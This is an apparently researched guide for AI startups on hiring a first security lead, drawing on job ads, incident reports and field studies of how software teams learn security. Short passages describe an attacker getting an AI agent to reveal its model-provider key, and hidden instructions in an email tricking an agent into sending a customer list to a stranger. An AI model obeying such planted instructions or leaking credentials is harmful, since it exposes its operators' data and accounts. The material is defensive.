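Gupta would have a first hire spend 40% of their time on engineering, 25% on compliance, 15% on incidents, and 10% each on culture and planning. That leaves about 16 of a quarter's 65 working days for compliance. Gupta estimates that a security questionnaire takes 8 to 20 hours without standard answers. Three questionnaires would take three to eight days, but ten would take 10 to 25 and could take time from engineering, which is a good reason to write standard answers in the first month.

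### How Segment removed its engineers' cloud keys

Segment's engineers used to reach Amazon's cloud with permanent keys, which a tool called aws-vault stored on their laptops. The company was adding a new cloud account every week or two, and managing everyone's access was getting complicated. Johnson, in *Secure access to 100 AWS accounts*, describes how Segment replaced the keys:

1. It connected its single sign-on service to one central cloud account. From there, employees could enter only the accounts their team was allowed to use. The finance team, for example, could see the bills and nothing else.
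2. Segment's tooling team wrote aws-okta, a near drop-in replacement for aws-vault. Engineers ran commands as before, approved the login on their phones and received temporary credentials.
3. Each team got a ready-made settings file, which one command installed.
4. Segment deleted every employee's permanent keys.

According to tl;dr sec, every engineer had switched within two to three weeks of the security team starting work on the change. Johnson says it went smoothly mainly because aws-okta was a good tool. Engineers hardly had to change how they worked, and the tool could open the right account in a couple of seconds, while their old browser bookmarks had stopped working. Deleting the keys probably helped too, since nobody could go back to the old method.

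This is Johnson's account of his own success, and Segment had advantages that many startups lack, including a tooling team and an existing single sign-on service. But a startup no longer has to write its own tool for temporary logins, because the big cloud providers now offer them through single sign-on. The lead should try the change on a few engineers first and give overnight training jobs their own identity, so that a run doesn't fail when somebody's login expires.

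Another of Johnson's projects went less well. He offered to handle all of the developers' secrets, and they assumed this included replacing old keys and tracking who owned each one. The project dragged on until he reduced its scope and told the engineers what he would no longer do. Unlike removing the cloud keys, looking after everyone's secrets was ongoing work on top of his existing job. The single sign-on work also made later improvements easier. Segment's *Access Service* describes a system for granting temporary access that the company built on top of single sign-on.

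### Extra duties at an AI company

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, learned about some of these duties from an expensive incident. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine and accessing them through a vibe-coded web app. According to METR (2026), a flaw in the app silently disabled its login. An attacker found the app, asked an agent for the key it used to reach a model provider, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR missed the spending because the credits were free, so it received no bill, and because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange errors.

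METR had strong logins and a SOC 2 report before the incident. Afterward, it tightened its rules about putting company credentials on outside machines, began reviewing the security of apps that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could. It has since hired a security lead. A lead at another AI company could introduce all three measures in the first month.

**Weights and clusters.** The lead should begin by finding every copy of the weights, including backups, old checkpoints and anything on researchers' own machines, because, as RAND (2024) points out, a thief can take a less secure copy however well the company protects the main one. The lead should then reduce the number of people who can read the files. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

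The figure of "the low tens" comes from a discussion of leading labs. At a company of 30, that could be half the staff, so a startup should aim lower. Researchers will object less if they can still use the model through an interface that returns its answers but doesn't let them copy the file. On a shared cluster, the lead can also separate permission to start a training job from permission to copy the finished model.

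**Code written by models.** AI agents write and run code that nobody has read. METR's job advertisement *Platform Engineer, Application Security* describes work that includes containing agents that run such code for days at a time, some powered by early versions of unreleased models. A startup could begin by running each job on a fresh machine that has no company credentials and can reach only a few websites, then deleting the machine. The lead can test this setup with a harmless program that tries to reach an internal server.

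This problem is harder for companies whose customers run their own code on the company's systems. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and training software, is one of them. Its job posting *Member of Technical Staff* therefore makes the first security hire responsible for keeping each customer's data and training jobs separate from other customers'.

**Partners' material.** Apollo Research's three access levels determine who may know about a project. METR uses six, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains how it makes them part of daily work. The names of documents and chat channels start with the access level, so people don't have to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which colleagues use even when they all know which model it is. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers.

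New employees at METR practise with a colleague who asks them awkward questions about confidential work. This helps because some leaks are easy to miss. For example, telling someone that METR doesn't have access to one model may help them guess which one it does have, and a meeting's name may show up on the display outside the room. METR also logs and reviews every slip and near miss.

Labels alone don't guarantee that data is stored in the right place. While investigating a second incident in May 2026, METR found that a database meant only for data from public models also contained some sensitive output. A bug in a public tool could have exposed that output, though METR believes the attackers never reached it. A lead who introduces levels should therefore search the least protected storage for data that doesn't belong there.

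Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this kind of separation the central principle for protecting research insights. They say the lower levels of protection mostly extend ordinary business practice, so a startup can adopt them without building a secret laboratory.

**AI agents' permissions.** An agent that sorts support emails only needs to read one mailbox and write drafts. If it runs with a founder's login, hidden instructions in an email could trick it into sending the customer list to a stranger. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and allied agencies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its approved tasks require. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions, and a person should approve high-stakes actions. The guidance also recommends giving agents little autonomy at first and increasing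 it in stages.

The lead could start with a table of every agent, listing its owner, what it can read and change, and when its access expires. *Founder or first head of security*, a guide on Gupta's website, recommends naming owners for agents, keys and accounts used by programs while the engineering team is small. Sorting them out can take several quarters once there are thousands and nobody remembers who created them.

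### Work to put off

McCarthy's advice to first security hires on ramimac.me centers on leverage. Because one person can't do all the security work, the lead should choose tasks that multiply other people's effort or keep security improvements from being undone. For example, changing the default storage settings protects every storage area that colleagues create later, while fixing one exposed area protects only that area.

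A public bug bounty fails this test early on. McCarthy expects mostly noise, even if the company pays someone to sort the reports. If the product is full of flaws, the lead gets a great many reports in no useful order. McCarthy would publish instructions for reporting flaws, use scanners to find the easy ones, and then invite a few reputable researchers to a private program. Johnson also warns about the upkeep, though he thinks paying for the sorting can help.

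McCarthy would also postpone these:

- **Breaking into the company's own systems.** A new hire can easily find impressive flaws, but repeatedly showing up other teams sets the wrong tone. McCarthy would hire professional testers within the first year, for $10,000 to $20,000.
- **Writing custom training.** It takes a lot of time, and he thinks people learn more from dealing with the lead in person.
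- **Switching on every scanner rule.** This fills a dashboard with problems and feels productive. He prefers a few reliable rules for the most important systems.
- **Doing compliance by hand.** Software can collect much of the evidence that auditors want.
- **Starting a big engineering project alone.** The lead will keep getting interrupted, and easier improvements will have to wait.

The last item is a problem for AI companies whose customers run their own code on the company's machines, because isolating that code may be both a big project and the most urgent one. McCarthy makes an exception for a critical, unusual risk if the company assigns enough people or another team shares the work. The founders should agree to this before the lead starts.

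McCarthy also tells first hires to put off fixing some problems. For each problem, they should ask what would change if they waited a quarter, and record the ones they postpone. An outdated internal tool with no sensitive data can probably wait, but the theft at METR shows that a stolen key with no spending cap can't.

McCarthy warns security engineers against doing only the kind of work they know best. An expert in code review may want to start with the product, but McCarthy thinks that at most startups, hardware keys and similar login methods reduce risk more than any project to secure the product's code.

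### Spreading habits without approving everything

Suppose 20 engineers each make three changes a week, and the security lead spends half an hour reviewing each change. Reviews then take 30 hours a week. If only one change in ten needs the lead's attention, they take three hours a week.

The lead can publish a short list of changes that need a review, such as putting an app on the internet, copying a partner's data or giving an agent new permissions. For everything else, engineers can ask themselves a few questions. RunReveal suggests asking whether one customer could see another's data and whether the code contains any secrets. Johnson advises starting by offering reviews to teams that want them. This won't cover everything, but word spreads if the reviews are useful.

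Secure defaults reduce the number of decisions even more. Apollo Research's *Security Engineer* calls for "paved roads", ready-made ways of working that make the safe option the easiest. For example, a researcher could use a company template with a working login to show colleagues a dashboard, instead of running it on a personal machine or waiting for approval.

Johnson also thinks security engineers should build software themselves. Doing so teaches them how the company's systems work and lets other engineers see them contributing something besides extra tasks. He questions playing pranks on people who leave laptops unlocked, because it may damage the trust a lead needs. Similarly, METR praises people for handling confidential information carefully, as well as asking them to report lapses.

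Some emergency measures will still feel like punishment. After the March theft, METR immediately revoked all of the researcher's access, then copied and wiped their laptop. These steps are sensible when nobody knows how much an attacker has reached, but a colleague who isn't expecting them may conclude that reporting a mistake means losing your laptop and perhaps your job. The lead should explain the measures in advance, for example during the practice incident, and get the affected employee working again quickly.

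Johnson wants everyone to ask each month how the company is more secure than it was a month earlier. A change that stays in place when the lead is on holiday, such as new projects automatically getting temporary keys, is a better answer than the number of reviews held.

### Reporting line, authority and budget

A first hire often reports to the chief technology officer (CTO). In Raydar's *Founding Security Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for an unnamed AI company that automates customer interviews, the new engineer reports to a co-founder who is also CTO. This puts the lead close to the people who have to make the fixes, but the CTO is also responsible for shipping on time, so the lead should also meet regularly with the chief executive. Moss, in *19 Surprising Questions to Ask Before Accepting a First Security Hire Offer*, warns that a first hire may join a team that has never worked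 with a security person. The new manager may not know what to ask for or how to judge the results.

The lead needs permission to act alone in an emergency. When METR learned in May that attackers were targeting it, it switched off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it investigated. A lead who needs approval from three executives on a weekend can't respond that fast. The incident plan should list the services the lead may switch off without asking and set a deadline for a founder to confirm the decision.

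Giving the lead the power to stop a launch is more contentious. RAND's report on securing model weights describes five levels of security, and only the top two include a security team with the power to refuse compromises on security. The fourth level is meant to withstand routine operations by leading state groups. Most startups aren't trying to do that, so they can manage with a temporary veto. For example, the lead could pause a launch for up to two days if it would expose customer data, a partner's material or weights. The chief executive would then decide whether to go ahead and, if so, record the reason and a date for the repair.

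It is even better to involve the lead before there is a launch to stop. METR's *Chief Information Security Officer*, another job advertisement, has the person advise on new partnerships and access to models before METR commits to them. At a startup, a founder could spend half an hour with the lead before promising a lab that only three employees will see its model.

The lead also needs a budget. Gupta estimates that a SOC 2 audit costs $15,000 to $30,000 a year. McCarthy's penetration test brings the total to $25,000 to $50,000, not including software or help with an incident. The founders should set aside this money when they approve the salary, so that the lead doesn't spend the first quarter asking for it.

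Holloway's *Setting Up Your First Security Hire for Success* (2023) advises founders to support the lead publicly and listen when the lead raises a serious problem. Even a good lead will have incidents, so founders should measure success by how quickly the company recovers and whether similar incidents happen again. Johnson advises security leads without executive support to find another company.

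### Engineer or programme manager

Gupta's website has advice that supports both sides of this dispute. His chapter on the first security hire tells founders not to hire anyone who can't code, because a person who can review changes and configure systems is far more useful than one who only writes policies. But *Founder or first head of security*, also on the site, describes the first job as programme work, mostly questionnaires, audit evidence, policies and helping to close sales. It warns that a strong security engineer in that job will be unhappy doing spreadsheet work while the queue keeps growing.

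The security specialist Luca Carettoni, quoted in *How to Build a Startup Security Team* (Lutsky, 2021), would choose a first security lead based on what the company needs. If customers are demanding compliance, he recommends someone who understands the technology and can also talk to auditors. If the company needs to secure the product itself, he recommends a strong security engineer who can balance security against usability and features.

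A company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model, runs it on a standard cloud service and sells it to banks will probably get more from a programme manager or an experienced generalist than from a security engineer. Its existing engineers can fix the technical problems with a few hours of outside help. A company that trains its own valuable weights, runs untrusted code or tests partners' unreleased models needs an engineer first, because mistakes in those systems are hard to correct with a policy. The engineer should still be able to talk to customers. If founders aren't sure which they need, they can list the security tasks from the last three months and mark those that required changes to code or systems.

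An engineer should know before taking the job how much compliance work it involves. In the interview, the founders could show a real questionnaire with the customer's name removed and ask the candidate to answer a question whose honest answer is no. They can also use one of Gupta's scenarios and ask what the candidate would do in the first hour after learning that customer data may have leaked. Good candidates establish the facts, contain the damage and tell the right people before they get absorbed in the technical investigation. Carettoni considers general security certificates nearly useless for judging engineers and would rather look at their code or published research.

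A CISO is usually the wrong first hire. Gupta recommends a title such as senior security engineer or head of security, and would reserve CISO for an experienced executive in a strategic role. He thinks a company that needs a CISO probably needs more than one security person. Holloway's *Characteristics of a Great Early-Stage Security Hire* (2023) argues that founders need someone who can do the daily work now and build a team later. McCarthy also warns against hiring someone whose main strength is building teams.

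The title can also cause trouble later. If a 25-person company makes a mid-career engineer its CISO, it will have to demote them or work around them when it needs an executive. However, Lutsky also quotes Donnie Hasseltine, a chief security officer, who advises companies to hire someone in that role early if they can afford to, and build from there. This makes most sense if the company's partners expect to negotiate with an executive and the executive is still willing to set up laptops.

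### What AI companies advertise for

Recent job advertisements mostly favour engineers. Inception Labs' *Member of Technical Staff, Security Engineering* (2026) is for someone who writes production code, and it excludes candidates who have worked only in compliance, IT or policy. An exception is AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Its founding security lead would secure the company, but would also spend much of the time with customers' security chiefs and help write the company's public standard for agents.

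| Employer | Date | Role | Main emphasis | Advertised pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime Intellect | by April 2026 | first dedicated security hire | isolating customers, protecting weights and training systems | $180,000–350,000 |
| AIUC | by May 2026 | founding security lead | customers' trust and a public standard | $150,000–300,000 |
| Inception Labs | 23 May 2026 | first or early security leader | product security, audits and incidents | not given |
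| Raydar, for a client | 14 August 2026 | first security engineer | protecting voice, face and device data | not given |
| Apollo Research | late August 2026 | engineer joining a team of three | safe defaults, sandboxes and access control | $214,000–280,000 in San Francisco |
| METR | early September 2026 | CISO | strategy, leading a new team and hands-on work | $402,048–578,583 |

Neither Apollo Research nor Inception Labs requires experience in securing AI systems. Apollo says it wants security practitioners who can learn about AI safety, rather than AI safety specialists who can learn security. This should help startups, since far more people know how to secure a cloud account than a training cluster. METR's advertisement shows that a CISO at a small organisation may still need to read access policies and investigate incidents personally.

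Leading labs once went through a version of this stage. Matt Knight told OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024) that he started his career as an electrical engineer, joined OpenAI in 2020 and built its security, privacy and IT programmes. By mid-2024, Anthropic wanted 15 years in the industry and four in management for its *Engineering Manager, Security*, because there was already a small team to lead. Anthropic's *Team Pillars* now describes separate teams for areas including identity, software development, cloud infrastructure, incidents and hardware. Cohere's *Chief Information Security Officer (CISO)*, seen in May 2026, is for an executive who will run a global programme and represent the company in public.

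These advertisements show what employers want but not which hires succeeded, and some list too many duties. Prime Intellect lists 17 for its first hire, from network design to winning over large customers. Gupta thinks overloading is the most common reason this hire fails. A founder who borrows from such a list should choose four or five duties for the first quarter and write down who will handle the rest. A 30-person company that tests a lab's models might advertise for a lead to remove permanent keys, isolate model-written code, control access to the lab's material and run the incident plan. The operations manager would continue to handle laptops and staff departures, and an outside firm would prepare the audit.

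## Whether a team can learn security without an expert

A startup can leave security to its engineers only if they can learn it. Hiring an expert also depends on learning, because colleagues have to pick up the expert's habits. Two research groups that followed software teams seem to give opposite answers about how this learning happens. A team in Florida changed after its one security-trained engineer got everyone involved, while teams in Britain changed after a few hours of workshops with no security expert present.

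### Eight months inside a software team

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) is based on the fieldwork of a doctoral student from the University of South Florida who took a job as a software engineer at an American company with offices around the world. He worked there three days a week for eight months and took notes on what his colleagues did. His team had five software engineers and made two security-related products. About two months before he arrived, management had told the team to build security into every stage of development.

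One of the five engineers had a strong background in security. Management made him the team's representative in a company-wide security group, in addition to his normal job.

For the first three months, management's order produced little except compliance tickets in the team's task tracker. Some came from a US government security framework and others from a public checklist for web applications. The security-trained engineer and one colleague worked through them outside the team's shared plan for each work period. The other engineers heard about the tickets only in brief updates at the morning meeting, where people called the work "burning cycles". The security-trained engineer told the researcher that the work took a lot of time and nobody was acting on the results. Tuladhar and colleagues saw no effect on how the team wrote software.

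In the third month he began to draw up threat models of the two products and showed the first one to his colleagues, who started to discuss how the product's parts communicated. The researcher had already found that one product used the same cryptographic key pair for every customer in a certain set-up, and the security-trained engineer then found a similar problem elsewhere. Someone also found a private key on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. Colleagues first replied that the company didn't advertise the server's address. After they talked through what an attacker could do with the key, the lead engineer said he was excited about the security work.

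With several flaws on the list, the security-trained engineer proposed a meeting to score them. He borrowed the method from the team's usual planning, in which everyone privately estimates how much work a task will take. It went like this:

1. Everyone read the tickets and background notes before the meeting.
2. Each person gave every flaw a risk score. They used a scheme called DREAD, which considers the damage an attack could do, how easily an attacker could find, carry out and repeat it, and how many users it would affect.
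3. When scores differed, people explained their reasons, which brought out misunderstandings.
4. They scored the flaw again until they agreed, and used the results to decide what to fix first.

In the first meeting, one engineer tried to move things along by accepting everyone else's score. The lead engineer told him he had to defend his own score or say what had changed his mind.

The expert learned from these discussions too. The lead engineer explained that the private key was on the public server because the company used to install its product on customers' machines over the network. It had stopped doing so years earlier, but staff still used the same method to set up test machines. The expert needed this history to know that the installation script could safely be moved to an internal server, and the two of them worked with the network engineers to move it.

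The team held three scoring meetings. By the end of the study it had 15 security tickets besides the compliance ones, some of them for flaws that could let an attacker run programs on the company's systems. It approved eight for development and scheduled six, but urgent customer requests then pushed back two of the six. One fix had to wait because about 20 customer sites still used an older system. In one planning meeting, after the team added a few security tickets, the lead engineer asked for some "real tickets" as well.

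What engineers did without a security ticket is better evidence of learning. Several added checks on user input and asked each other where to find existing code for this. Before the scoring meetings, one engineer had dismissed such a check because only administrators could use the form. Afterward, another argued for checking even the fields that only support staff filled in, because it took little effort. An engineer also warned a different team about a possible flaw in its web application.

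### What the expert added

Tuladhar and colleagues conclude that an expert who works inside the team can be instrumental in starting a security culture, and they recommend this approach to small and medium-sized companies. That supports hiring early, but the expert in their study had already been there for more than 18 months with little effect. He had reported some of the same flaws before, and the new attention surprised him because his colleagues hadn't been interested.

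By then, management had made security an official goal, and colleagues had begun to treat his advice as part of his job. The threat models and scoring meetings connected security to the product the team was building. He and the researcher also built harmless demonstration attacks to show that some flaws were real, which he said he'd never had time to do alone.

The researcher had a security background, found one of the first flaws and helped build the attacks, so for eight months the team had two people with security training. A startup that hires one expert might see less change. The study covered only one team and had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these changes mattered most. It also ended about five months after the threat models appeared, too soon to know whether the habits would last.

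A careful generalist could probably have run the scoring meetings, but might have missed some of the flaws. When an important customer asked for access to hidden settings, the engineers designed a feature without considering security, because they assumed that only support staff would use it. The security-trained engineer saw that it might let someone run commands or gain extra privileges. When the team discussed this, they realised that the design gave more access than the customer needed, and dropped it. The engineers knew the product well enough to improve the design, but they needed an expert to point out the risk.

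### Six hours of workshops

*Interventions for Long Term Software Security* (Weir, Becker and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops meant to help teams that have no security expert to ask. The lead author, Charles Weir of Lancaster University, ran the workshops at three organisations, for a total of six hours over about three months at each.

The first session was a game in which players act as product managers, who decide what developers work on. They spend a limited budget on security improvements and then find out which attacks get through. Winning is nearly impossible, so players have to decide which risks to accept. In the next session, developers listed who might attack their product and how, and discussed what to do about it. Shorter monthly meetings kept the team talking about security.

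| Team | Staff hours | Changes soon afterwards | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a dozen developers at a company of 50 | 58 | automatic check for vulnerable packages; review of users' permissions; monthly study of a common flaw | package check still routine; monthly study abandoned |
| Tiny non-profit startup with two managers and two student developers | 24 | safer laptops and keys; threat models for new projects | new students practise threat modelling; code reviews cover security |
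| About a dozen staff at a multinational | 44 | better communication, but no change the researchers could credit to the workshops | no reply |

The 50-person company shows what ordinary developers can contribute. Before the workshops, its developers thought of security as improving their code line by line. During the threat session, they realised that their customers competed with each other, so a permissions mistake could reveal one customer's plans to another. A visiting expert might have checked the permissions anyway, but the developers knew which customers were rivals.

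*Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security*, by Weir, Blair and colleagues, reports that getting this company's package check to recognise obscure software took about a week of one person's time. Upgrading packages and making other security fixes then took most of the time set aside for improving the product's design. When the team lead asked developers to rate the process, they gave it an average of a little under 3 out of 5. The company was already interested in security, and the researchers think it might have started its monthly study of common flaws without their help.

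A year later, the package check was part of every release, although the company had never managed to clear all the warnings it raised. The monthly study had stopped because nobody had time to fix the problems it found. The company had also tried having one developer secretly insert flaws for colleagues to catch. That ended after someone made an honest mistake and a colleague accused them of being the saboteur.

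The non-profit startup's example is more encouraging for small companies because it began with almost no security knowledge. One of its students became interested in security during the workshops and later gave a talk on it to newer students. A year on, that student was about to start a cybersecurity traineeship.

These results are promising, but they come mostly from what participants told the researchers. The follow-up consisted of phone interviews with the leaders of two teams, and nobody tested whether the teams' software had become harder to attack. The study also didn't include similar teams that went without workshops, so Weir and colleagues had to use each team's earlier plans to estimate what would have happened anyway.

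The teams also didn't learn entirely without experts. The researchers didn't consider themselves security experts, but Weir had been technical lead on a mobile money product, where his team developed the threat exercise with help from a security consultant. He and his colleagues chose what to include after interviewing 15 security professionals. A founder who copies the workshops is relying on those people's judgement, which is much cheaper than hiring one of them, and may do better than a founder who invents a workshop from scratch.

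### A larger trial with local facilitators

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating software security*, then tried a version that people inside each organisation could run. They tested it with 88 developers at eight organisations, from a surveying company with 20 staff to a government department with 6,000. The researchers spent an hour or two training one or two facilitators at each, and the three workshops took about five hours in total.

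After the same sort of game, developers with no training in threat modelling answered one question about their current project: "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" They wrote down every suggestion, then stuck coloured dots on the threats they considered most likely and most harmful.

The last workshop was about what to do when developers want to fix a flaw but can't get time for it, a problem the Florida team had also faced. Each small group took one of the main threats and worked out how dealing with it would benefit the organisation. A web development company created gold, silver and bronze security packages so customers could choose how much protection to pay for. The surveying company listed improvements to make when new clients wanted them, and later made some under new contracts.

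The researchers interviewed participants before the workshops and about three months after the start. They rated each group on each activity from 0 (never mentioned it) to 4 (did it in every new project). This table gives the average gains in two activities. Each group appears twice, once by expertise and once by who led the workshops.

| Groups | Number | Gain in assessing threats | Gain in involving product managers |
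| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low security expertise | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Led by a line manager | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Led by a security specialist | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Led by a developer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weir and colleagues conclude that the workshops helped most where people knew least about security, and when line managers led them. Both findings are encouraging for a startup without an expert, but beginners also had the most room to improve on a scale that stops at 4. The zero for security specialists is misleading too, because both of their groups already assessed threats before the workshops. The gap between managers and developers is more informative, since none of those six groups assessed threats beforehand. Weir and colleagues suggest that managers may be better trained in leading discussions and have more power to introduce new methods.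 At a startup, this would mean a founder or engineering lead should run the session, though two or four groups are too few to be confident.

Some of the eight organisations also had security specialists, so this wasn't a pure test of learning without them. The ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. When two researchers rated 12 activities separately, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. After they discussed their differences and started again, agreement rose to 0.46, and to 0.80 for the two activities in the table.

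The trial's biggest gap is that nobody checked whether the lists of threats were accurate or complete. The researchers assume that an imperfect list is much better than none, which seems right, but they warn that participants can miss threats they don't know about, particularly at small companies with no security expertise. An AI startup's list might include theft by a rival but leave out hidden code in model files. The trial shows that generalists can hold a useful discussion and get time for the fixes, but it doesn't show that they would identify every important threat.

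### When outside experts change little

Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) studied nearly the reverse situation, in which experts came in but the team's routines stayed the same. The researchers followed a development group of about 15 people for 13 months. Security consultants tested the group's product, reported the vulnerabilities and gave a training course. The developers understood security better afterwards. They fixed the reported flaws in the period they set aside for stabilising the product, but went on developing new features as before. They agreed that something needed to change but defended the way of working that prevented it.

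The consultants' job was to challenge and teach the developers, not to advise them on reorganising their work. According to Weir, Blair and colleagues, the pressure to add features left little attention for security, and the group's procedures weren't suited to a goal as vague as "improving security". Unlike adding a search function, that goal had no clear point at which a developer could call it finished.

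Türpe and others, including Poller, had similarly discouraging results from a single penetration test and workshop on a project with 37 members. The consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. A startup that pays for a test can avoid this by booking a second session for the testers and engineers to plan fixes together after the report arrives.

These cases make the Florida expert's first 18 months look less unusual. Experts can be right about the flaws and still have little influence if the company doesn't change how it plans its work. But the contrast with the Lancaster workshops may partly come from the researchers' methods. Poller and colleagues watched what developers did over many months, while Weir and colleagues relied mostly on what people said in workshops and interviews. They might have found more lapses if they had watched the 50-person company every week.

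### What startup developers know, and where they learn it

None of these teams was a typical young company trying to sell its first product. The startups studied in *We are a startup to the core* (Keküllüoğlu and Acar, 2022) come closer. Between August and November 2021, the researchers interviewed 16 developers and founders at Turkish technology startups. Nine of the companies had ten or fewer employees and five had 11 to 50.

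| Practice | Number of the 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Use outside packages | 16 |
| Consider security when choosing those packages | 2 |
| Regularly review each other's code | 9 |
| Do or buy security tests | 6 |
| Have a dedicated security team | 1 |
| Require security or privacy training | 2 |

At five companies, the team handled security together, and at two others someone checked it although it wasn't in their job description. Four had nobody in such a role. One developer said there was no such thing as security in the first phase of a startup, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was either running a security company or lying.

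These are small numbers from people describing their own employers, and most of those people were recruited through one freelancing website. The numbers don't show that the startups suffered more attacks than others, but they suggest that staff at a busy startup won't learn security unless someone organizes it. The two managers of the non-profit in the Lancaster study learned a lot in a few sessions, but somebody had to arrange them.

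External pressure got some of the Turkish founders to learn. One founder, who had no expert, downloaded about 100 documents from the data-protection authority's website and read them while travelling, to find out what could get him into trouble. Keküllüoğlu and Acar also noticed that startups whose founders came from larger companies had better organised development, and think such experience helps with security too. A company may therefore gain some security knowledge by hiring an ordinary engineer who has worked at a larger company. Founders could ask about security in interviews, even when they're hiring for other roles.

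For *Software security in practice* (2025), Assal, Morkonda and colleagues asked 13 developers in North America how they learned about security. Most had attended compulsory training when they joined their companies, but it usually covered general topics such as passwords and phishing. Only three said it included the security of the software they were writing. They learned more during their daily work. One developer's colleagues came to her desk when they found a flaw, drew the problem on the board and explained how to avoid it. Another said everything he knew about software security came from colleagues, especially new employees who knew more than he did.

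Colleagues can only teach each other what one of them already knows, though discussion can help them apply it better. They have to learn the rest from other sources, such as good documentation, a course or an adviser.

Sometimes people know what to do but don't think to do it. *Security Responses in Software Development* (Lopez, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which students, freelancers and professional programmers didn't write code to store passwords securely unless the instructions told them to. A line in the task description can fix this without an expert on staff, provided whoever writes the task knows to include it.

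Assal and colleagues cite research led by Weir, which found that Android developers tended to do more about security when they saw a need for it and had experts to consult. This fits the case for hiring an expert, but it doesn't prove that the experts caused the difference. A company that worries about security is more likely both to employ an expert and to give its developers time for security work.

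### Using the team's own work

The studies agree most that developers learn security when they apply it to something they are building, discuss it with the people building it with them, and have time to act on what they find. Compliance tickets in Florida met none of these conditions, because two people did them alone, outside the team's plan, with little visible result. The consultants in the study by Poller and colleagues improved people's knowledge, but the group had no place for it in its planning.

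A 12-person AI startup could combine the two methods in an afternoon. A founder asks who might harm whom, and how. A researcher mentions that the overnight training job uses the chief technology officer's login, so anyone who can edit the job could read every customer's data. The operations manager adds that a contractor who finished in June still has a company laptop. Everyone then scores the ten worst problems, and the founder puts the top three into next week's plan and assigns each to someone. If they postpone a fix to handle a customer's request, they agree on a new date for it.

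An expert could improve this meeting by pointing out threats the team missed and correcting bad guesses about how hard an attack would be. But an expert who did the same work alone and sent everyone a list of 40 problems would probably achieve less than the founder. The Florida study suggests that the expert also needs the meeting to learn how the product works and which fixes would break it.

The Lancaster workshops used only what participants already knew. A startup can now also ask an AI model what is missing from its list, though none of these field studies tested that.

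### Why the question is still open

The field studies mostly measured what people said, planned and did. These are reasonable signs of culture, but a team can discuss security well and still leave a serious vulnerability in its product. Tuladhar and colleagues came closest to measuring security itself, because they recorded actual flaws and what the team did about them. But a team might file more security tickets because it is looking harder, because its code is getting worse, or for both reasons.

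The companies may also be unusual. They agreed to let researchers in, so they were probably more interested in security than most, and the Lancaster researchers found many of their companies through industry contacts. None was an AI startup, so their developers didn't have model weights to protect or AI agents running code overnight. Much of the evidence is also older than its publication dates suggest. A 2018 workshop paper had already used material from the interviews that Assal and colleagues published in 2025.

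People may behave differently when they know that a researcher cares about security. Lopez and colleagues tried to avoid this in their study of two British software companies. At one company, they told a manager what they were studying but let the developers find out only gradually. The Florida researcher couldn't be as unobtrusive because he was helping to find the flaws.

Above all, nobody has compared similar companies with and without an expert, which researchers would need to do to find out whether an expert makes the difference. The Florida team had an expert throughout, and the Lancaster workshops took place in very different organisations, some with specialists and some without.

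### A study that could settle it

Serious breaches are too rare to be a practical measure of whether an expert helps. If 10% of startups had one each year and an expert halved the risk, researchers would need about 435 startups with an expert and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. At $250,000 each, the experts alone would cost about $109 million.

A more practical study could count serious flaws instead. It might recruit 80 AI startups with 10 to 40 employees and no security specialist, and assign them at random to four groups of 20:

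| | No expert | An expert in the team two days a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual way of working | 20 startups | 20 startups |
| Workshops, team scoring and reserved time for fixes | 20 startups | 20 startups |

The experts would leave after six months. Lending them to 40 companies would cost about $2 million, plus the cost of testing. An accelerator or a venture capital firm might be able to organise this, because it already works with many similar startups.

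Outside testers who didn't know which group a company belonged to would examine its systems at the start, after six months and a year later. They would have to tell companies about dangerous flaws immediately, which would help all four groups. If the startups averaged ten serious flaws each and typically differed from that by about five, the study could reliably detect an average difference of about three flaws between startups with and without an expert.

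The researchers should also test habits, for example by leaving a fake key in a shared notebook, with the founders' permission, and timing how long it takes somebody to report it. To measure blind spots, independent specialists would list the threats to each company and compare their list with the team's. This would answer the question that the Lancaster trial left open.

If the workshop groups did equally well with and without an expert, founders could rely on existing staff with more confidence. If only the groups with experts found the worst threats, good meetings wouldn't be enough. The final test would show whether the learning lasted. If companies' security got worse again after the expert left, they would need continuing help, not just a few months of teaching.

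A founder can test the team for blind spots now. The team first lists the security threats it knows about. An outside specialist then spends two hours with the engineers and writes a separate list without seeing theirs. At $300 an hour, this costs $600. If the specialist lists serious threats that nobody on the team had considered, the company has learned something its own staff couldn't have told it.

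## Which security failures an expert would prevent

Nobody has compared AI companies with and without a security expert, so the next best evidence is the failures that companies have admitted. For each failure, a founder can ask what would have prevented it and who would have thought to do that. Hindsight makes the answers look easier than they were. For example, it is obvious now that someone should have cancelled a particular key, but the people involved were busy with other work at the time.

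### Leaked keys at leading AI companies

In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub, a site for storing code, for passwords and keys leaked by companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* says that 65% of them had leaks that Wiz could verify. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* notes that this percentage covers only the companies with some presence on GitHub, so at most 32 companies had such leaks.

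GitHub and many companies already run scanners that catch obvious leaks, so Wiz searched in less obvious places:

- It read old versions of code, deleted copies of projects, logs from automated builds, and the short snippets that programmers share.
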